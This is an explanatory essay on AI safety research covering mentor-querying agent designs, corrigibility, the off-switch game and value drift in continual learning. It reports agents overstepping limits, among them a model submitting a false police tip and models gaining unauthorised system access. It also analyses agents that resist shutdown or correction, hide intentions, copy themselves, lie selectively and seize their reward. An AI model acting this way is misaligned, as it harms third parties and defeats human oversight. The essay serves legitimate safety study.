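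Some people who accept the division have since come to think that existing methods have largely solved the low-stakes half. That seems premature while feedback can still reward flattery. The GPT-4o episode was only partly low-stakes, because OpenAI could withdraw the flattering model within days but could not undo the effects of any advice that users had already followed.

The stakes depend on what an agent controls and how it is trained, as well as on its task. They are low when an assistant suggests a walk, but not when the same assistant controls the user's medication. Christiano says that if a training method creates high stakes, its designers cannot simply assume the stakes are low. Training may well create high stakes when an agent can influence its own feedback while it acts.

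### Asking someone who already knows

In the gym example, the assistant could work out the value of asking a question because it knew how bad a wrong booking would be. An agent facing a possible trap often does not know how bad a mistake would be and cannot safely find out. The designs that follow get this knowledge from a person who already avoids the traps.

In Kosoy's version, at each step the agent either acts or delegates to an adviser, whose action it then observes. The adviser never enters a trap and takes the best action at least occasionally. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and what the adviser would do. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the adviser might have taken the same action.

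Suppose an assistant is considering hill sprints for a user and has two hypotheses. Under the first, the user's knee is sound and a trainer would prescribe sprints in 20 percent of sessions. Under the second, sprints would ruin the knee and the trainer would never prescribe them. The assistant can learn about this risk without testing sprints itself by letting the trainer choose the workouts. If the trainer prescribes sprints even once, the second hypothesis is false and sprints are safe. If the trainer goes 20 sessions without prescribing them, the probability of the second hypothesis rises from 50 to about 99 percent.

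The agent can end up performing better than its adviser, who may choose good actions only rarely. When the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, Kosoy's upper bound on its average regret falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows about tenfold. But going from one hypothesis to a million multiplies the bound by at least a billion.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the restriction to a short list of hypotheses. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best. In this example, the assistant has three models and two plans:

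| Model of the user | Probability | Hill sprints | Walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound knee | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Weak knee | 26% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Undiagnosed heart disease | 4% | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that maximised average reward would choose sprints, which average 0.66, over walks, which average 0.55. With $\beta$ at 95 percent, the pessimistic assistant considers only the first two models. Under these, the worst result is 0.1 for sprints and 0.5 for walks, so it prefers walks. With $\beta$ at 99 percent, it considers all three models, finds that every plan could be worth 0, and hands the decision to its mentor. It also defers, with some randomness, when the mentor seems likely to do much better than its own cautious plan.

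Cohen and Hutter prove that a pessimistic enough agent will probably never be the first to cause any event in a very broad class. For each event that has not yet happened, the agent's list contains a model that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. No experience so far can count against this model. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering it, the agent will treat causing the event as the worst possible outcome. The designers only need a mentor who would not cause the event, and do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

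The required pessimism may be extreme. The chance that the agent causes the event is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where $w$ is the initial probability of the true model and $c$ is how likely the disaster version is relative to it. If $w$ is 1 percent and $c$ is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 5 percent takes a $\beta$ of 99.99995 percent. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would raise $w$ and ease the requirement. The agent would also leave harmless or welcome novelties to the mentor. And it is an idealisation, since nobody could compute its beliefs for a realistic set of models.

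In later work, Plaut, Zhu and Russell look for an approach that is easier to compute. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) scores each step by the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and multiplies the scores instead of adding them. The product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on every step, so an agent that is 99.9 percent safe at each step has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 5,000 steps.

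They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking its mentor falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose there are two actions, and which one is safe switches at thousands of points along a scale, such as the intensity of training. Each answer from the mentor covers only one short stretch of the scale, so an agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most of the others, and the small risks add up.

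The positive result requires the mentor's policy to be simple enough to learn in the ordinary way. It also requires what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their agent follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, but asks the mentor whenever the situation is unlike every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. The agent's risk beyond the mentor's then falls to zero over time.

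Progress can be very slow. If one number describes each situation, halving the limit on the extra risk takes roughly 8 times as many steps. If ten numbers are needed, it takes about 2 million times as many. An assistant can also avoid catastrophe without doing well. One that always recommends rest, for example, may be perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues posed doing both as an open problem, and the 2025 paper solved it for environments with permanent consequences, no resets and infinitely many possible situations.

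In all four designs, the agent asks a smaller and smaller share of the time. They differ in what they assume and promise:

| Design | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | The adviser avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally; situations and hypotheses are finite in number | Average regret against the best policy approaches zero as the agent plans further ahead |
| Cohen and Hutter | The agent's models include the true world and the mentor's true policy | The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and probably causes no unprecedented event |
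| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | The mentor's policy is learnable; its answers carry over to similar situations | The total extra risk of catastrophe approaches zero |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | As in 2024 | Average reward approaches at least the mentor's |

These results are encouraging, but they move much of the difficulty to the mentor. A trainer who does not know about the user's heart disease will prescribe sprints without realising the danger. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it. Cohen and Hutter add that a mentor whose own actions would never lead to disaster might still fail to recognise an agent's plan that would. Letting the mentor choose the action is therefore safer than asking the mentor to approve the agent's choice.

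The designs also differ in how they treat an unknown goal. Kosoy's theorem takes the reward function as given, and Cohen and Hutter's agent observes its reward at every step. Plaut and colleagues' agents never observe a reward and learn only from what the mentor does, so the same guarantee covers every reward function that satisfies local generalisation. They are therefore best suited to cases where nobody can write down the true reward, but they rely on taking advice before acting instead of learning from the results.

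### Noticing too late

Even a reversible mistake does harm until somebody notices it. Suppose an exercise plan injures 1 user in 1,000 each week and 50,000 people follow it. If the developers take 12 weeks to find the pattern, the plan will injure about 600 people. Those injuries may be permanent, even though the developers can correct the plan.

A 2026 case shows how long a mistake can go unnoticed. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip mentioned a person "matching the description", although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions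 forbade submitting anything destructive but "did not rule out form submissions".

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police had not known about the tip because their system had marked it as spam, so no investigator received it. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the incident as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and says the cases it describes had minimal effect. That seems right, but here a spam filter prevented the harm, and nobody corrected the model in time to prevent it.

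Haiku 4.5 was not revising its objective during the test. If it had been, it would have learned nothing from the consequences for the first 72 days, because nobody who could have given it feedback knew what had happened. The submission might even have counted as a success under a reward for completing tasks.

Anthropic took longer to discover a more serious incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it identified a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from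 January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which it could do thoroughly only once it knew what to look for, and found nothing else as severe.

Delay also weakens the low-stakes guarantee. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and its developers learn of a mistake after 72 days, $k$ is at least 72,000. With at most 1 point at stake per decision, the permitted loss $k\sqrt{T}$ is smaller than the total at stake only once $T$ exceeds $k^2$, or about 5.2 billion decisions, which would take the system about 14,000 years. The formula describes a worst case, and developers find most mistakes sooner, but it shows that whether a situation has low stakes can depend on whether the system is checked daily.

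Asking first would have prevented the false tip, if the model had recognised that it needed to ask. A police tip form looks much like any other contact form but has different consequences, so an agent that asks only in unfamiliar situations could easily treat it as familiar. Local generalisation fails if the agent measures similarity by appearance. Fortune also reported that, according to Anthropic, most of the behaviours it found were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. A model with that habit may not stop to ask either.

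Anthropic responded by immediately switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This removes the actions that could do lasting harm, but also the real consequences an agent could have learned from.

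## Whether the agent accepts and absorbs a correction

Even when developers notice a mistake in an agent's goal, their correction can fail. The agent may prevent them from making the change, or it may keep pursuing its old goal after they change the reward function.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

Suppose the fitness assistant still has its original weights, under which a week of dawn runs scores 12 and a week of lunchtime walks 10.8. It learns that the user is about to triple the weight on sleep. After the change it would recommend walks. But it has to judge that future by its current weights, which score each week of walks 1.2 points lower than a week of runs. Over a year, it would lose about 62 points. If the assistant can prevent the change and lose fewer points than that, perhaps by steering the user away from the settings page, it will.

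This argument for goal preservation doesn't require anything like a survival instinct. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, suggests picturing an agent that learns its values as a series of agents, each of which would naturally use its own values to choose its successor's. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the agent that foresaw changes to its reward function avoided the user for this reason. Shutdown is the extreme case. *Utility indifference* explains that an agent will resist shutdown by default if it can connect being shut down with the later failure of its goals.

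*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes part of this. It argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. The argument is about what counts as irrational, and in discussion its defenders accept that it does not predict what an agent will do, so it gives designers limited reassurance. An assistant that compares plans by their total score under its present weights will prefer the plan that keeps those weights, whether or not rationality requires it to compare plans that way. Researchers have also reported that some language models act to protect their existing values from training.

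### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let a person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. As in an assistance game, the robot wants whatever is best for the person. Being off is worth 0, but the robot does not know how much the action is worth.

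*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. An AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice will approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 points come from avoiding the bookings Alice would have disliked.

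In general, let $G$ be the chance that the action is good multiplied by its average benefit when it is, and let $L$ be the chance that it is bad multiplied by its average harm. Acting at once is worth $G-L$, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth $G$. The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is then

$$\Delta=\min(G,\,L)$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's expected gain from leaving its off switch connected is never negative if the person decides rationally, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The result depends on the person's decision carrying information. If the switch were triggered at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

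People also make mistakes. If Alice gives the wrong answer a share $\varepsilon$ of the time, waiting is worth $G(1-\varepsilon)-L\varepsilon$. When the action looks good on average, waiting beats acting at once only if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{L}{G+L}$$

The first two rows below use Neth's figures for the value of the booking, and the last row makes Rob more confident still:

| Possible value of the booking | Book at once | Ask Alice, who never errs | Error rate above which Rob stops asking |
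|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Rob's incentive to ask shrinks much faster than its doubt does. In the last row, Rob still thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Alice will dislike the hotel, but one wrong answer in 10,000 is enough to make asking worse than not asking. Even if Alice were perfectly reliable, a delay that lost a hundredth of a point would have the same effect.

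Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. Neth accepts that overruling a mistaken person can be reasonable, but only if the agent's starting beliefs are reasonable too. The game was supposed to spare designers from writing the correct reward function. If safety depends on the agent's initial probabilities for what people want, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

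Neth also distinguishes listening from obeying. If Alice errs 2 percent of the time in the second row, deferring is worth about 39.7, slightly less than booking at once. Hearing Alice's answer does Rob no harm, but Rob would book the hotel whatever it was. An agent can therefore welcome feedback and still ignore an instruction to stop. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case may even avoid information, because it could be misleading.

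Designers could try to keep the agent permanently unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies is less useful. The loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from.

### When the agent has little left to learn

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection.

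Suppose an agent has three equally likely candidates for its true goal. It would achieve 10 by pursuing the right one and 0 by pursuing either of the others. People know the goal but are less capable, so they would achieve 6 without the agent's help. Acting on a guess is worth only 3.3 on average, less than 6, so the agent would rather let people switch it off. But it may also be able to avoid shutdown, watch people until it knows the goal, and then pursue the goal itself, which is worth 10. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is uncertain about the goal.

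One possible repair is to make the agent believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people. This undermines its reason for deferring. It deferred because it expected people to pursue the right goal without it, and if they would, their behaviour reveals the goal. Another possible repair is to make the agent's uncertainty about the goal impossible to resolve by any observation, but the agent would then average over the possible goals and treat the average as a fixed goal.

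The outcome therefore depends on the goal the agent would reach after seeing all the evidence. Nobody needs to correct the agent if that goal is right, but if it is wrong, the agent has as much reason to resist correction as one that started with a fixed wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might ask which colour people like, but no answer would reveal that the paperclips were a mistake.

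*Updated deference is not a strong argument…* argues that the objection should not count heavily against making agents uncertain about their goals, though the approach may have other problems. According to a comment in that discussion, the two sides disagree about whether researchers will find a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. Designers still need such a procedure because uncertainty does not by itself keep an agent correctable once it has all the evidence. Researchers who expect to find one have little reason to worry about the objection. Those who want agents to accept correction often want it as a safeguard in case nobody finds one, and uncertainty doesn't provide that safeguard.

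An assistant with a few months of data about one user will still be uncertain about a great deal, so deferring will often be its best choice. This protection weakens as an agent gets better at learning about people and at predicting what it will learn.

### Editing an agent that expects the edit

Developers normally correct an agent without relying on its willingness. They watch it, stop it, edit it and restart it, as Sony AI's team did with GT Sophy. Byrnes, who raises the problem of correction among other objections to Silver and Sutton's proposal, calls this routine "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to work well for some time. Developers could correct the boat that circled in CoastRunners by rewarding it for passing waypoints or by removing the targets from the lagoon.

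Byrnes argues that the routine fails once an agent plans well enough to anticipate it. Someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch from home. Similarly, an agent that expects its developers to edit it if they see what it wants can hide its intentions and copy itself to computers they do not control. Some of those steps are irreversible, so the developers might not get a second attempt.

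Less capable agents would probably try such things earlier and fail. Those failures could serve as a warning, but Byrnes expects developers to train the visible ones away and believe they have solved the problem. Products would keep improving in the meantime, so developers could not tell from commercial success how close the routine was to failing.

Byrnes thinks training can remove dishonesty from current systems, as it can other faults. In 2025, Byrnes predicted that companies would soon correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model without any new ideas, because they can penalise flagrant lying as easily as they can reward a correct mathematical answer.

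The disagreement is about dishonesty that nobody catches. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of an agent's lies, and that a lie earns 1 point if they miss it and loses 1 if they catch it. An agent that lies at random loses 0.8 points per lie on average, so training will discourage it. But an agent that can tell which lies the reviewers will miss can earn 1 point per lie by telling only those. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned a similar distinction when they singled out the few users who rewarded harmful advice. Training against dishonesty is probably worthwhile wherever people can check the work, but it is much weaker evidence about how an agent will behave where they can't.

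### A new reward function and an old policy

If the agent does nothing to prevent a change to its reward function, the effect depends on whether it uses that function to plan. Some agents use it whenever they plan, so a new function changes their plans immediately. Many trained policies never use it. In the methods that developers commonly use to train language models, only the training algorithm needs the reward, and the policy can work well without representing it.

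*Reward is not the optimization target* describes an agent that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The agent may later work out that the button produces the reward, but its training has never strengthened a habit of seeking the button. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the agent to press it again, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. Here goal preservation helps the designers, although the agent might still have a reason to control the button so that nobody else could change its values.

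The post offers this as a provisional model, mainly for methods that adjust a policy directly. Under this model, correction can be difficult because a new reward function affects such a policy only through behaviour the policy still tries. Suppose the fitness assistant has settled on dawn runs and recommends walks only one week in a thousand. After the user triples the weight on sleep, walks would score 26.8 and dawn runs 24, but the assistant would try walks only once in 19 years on average. Without experience of the higher score, it would keep recommending dawn runs despite the correction.

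Agents that plan with a learned value function can go wrong in a different way, because that function may predict reward poorly in a new situation. Byrnes illustrates this with people who refuse to try an addictive drug. The drug would be intensely rewarding, but they judge the plan by their current values and decide against it. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that changes how the drug affects them, which amounts to editing their own reward function to suit their values. This is admirable in a person, but a designer would not want an agent to edit a reward function the designer had just corrected.

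Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its reward expressed. In 2022 Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it with CoinRun, a simple platform game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Editing the reward function could not have fixed this, because the function was already right. The agent needed to train on levels where the coin was not at the end.

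An agent that learns continually gets some of this experience automatically. Byrnes points out that when such an agent does something new, the reward updates its value function, so the situation is no longer new the next time. The exceptions are irreversible actions and situations the agent deliberately avoids. If the agent avoids a correction, it never has the experience that might have taught it to value the correction.

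Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that later training can change a language model a great deal, though not always as its developers intend. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests that the broad change may be easier for the model to learn than the narrow one. People can also fine-tune openly released models for harmful purposes. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, work by O'Brien and colleagues in 2025 showed that the strongest current defence is to filter dangerous material out of a model's original training data. This fits the idea that fine-tuning can remove a model's restraint more easily than it can teach the model knowledge it lacks.

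The failed recoveries in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest that improvements are harder to achieve reliably. Later training can also add unwanted faults, such as a readiness to give in to objections, which Yao and colleagues measured. All these results concern behaviour. If a model stops misbehaving after a correction, behavioural tests alone cannot always show whether its aim has changed or whether it acts on the same aim in fewer situations.

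### Goals that change during use

An agent's goals might also change when nobody has tried to correct them. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, considers this possibility for agents built on language models. It defines a continual learner as an agent whose updates during use persist, whether in the model's parameters, its stored memories, or the software and tools around it. Some coding agents already learn in a simple way by keeping text files of lessons from earlier work.

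An agent's work can also change it. Developers can choose training tasks with safety in mind, but by default nobody does this for the tasks an agent meets in use. People whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an agent that learns from similar incentives might too.

An agent might also change its goals by reflecting on them. The series describes value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of something simpler and broader. Suppose the fitness assistant starts with two separate goals, to follow the user's instructions and to protect the user's health. These conflict when the user asks for a plan that would damage a knee. The assistant concludes that instructions matter only because they usually serve health, and saves that conclusion. Months later, the user tells it to stop sending reminders,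 but it keeps sending them because they are good for the user. Each step is understandable, but the assistant has become harder to correct.

Agents that share memories or parameter updates could also pass goals to each other. A goal that involves gaining influence might spread especially well, because agents with that goal have a reason to pass it on.

The series argues that pre-release tests become less informative about agents like these, because months of accumulated memories are hard to simulate. Stephanie Chan similarly notes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model. But continual learning could let developers retrain an agent soon after it misbehaves in an unfamiliar situation. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* counts this as a possible benefit, but cautions that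 a method that teaches new skills well may not correct values equally well.

Researchers disagree about how much goals will drift. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* takes seriously the possibility that agents will reflect only on their strategies, or that good initial training will give them motives that survive reflection. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, a survey for the same series, eight of nine respondents expected these agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected reflection to cause significant drift in the first such agents able to transform the economy. The organisers call the survey low-effort, and it is far too small to settle anything, but it suggests that researchers can expect reflection without expecting drift. One respondent thought that agents are most likely to reflect when their tendencies conflict or their goals give no clear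 answer in a new situation, and that reflection is less likely to change an agent that already has a single goal.

A reader of *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* objects that the post omits wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. The reply concedes that the post should have mentioned wireheading, and that continual learning makes access to the reward mechanism more likely. It still treats wireheading as less central, because a model might also gain that access during ordinary training and a continual learner need not have it. The same reader sees a benefit the post missed. If an agent and its overseer both keep learning, the overseer may be able to catch up when the agent finds a weakness in the overseer's judgement.

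How easily people can reverse a change depends on where the agent stores it. If the fitness assistant has written "health comes before instructions" in a notes file, an engineer can read the line and delete it. If training has spread the same conclusion across billions of parameters, the engineer may notice it only from the assistant's behaviour, and may have to restore an older version that lacks everything the assistant has learned since. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* therefore recommends keeping as much of an agent's learning as possible in text that people can inspect, edit and roll back. Byrnes doubts that text would be enough for an AI that had to invent whole new fields of knowledge, and argues that such an AI would need continual changes to its parameters. Most everyday jobs do not involve that kind of invention, so readable memories may be enough for them.
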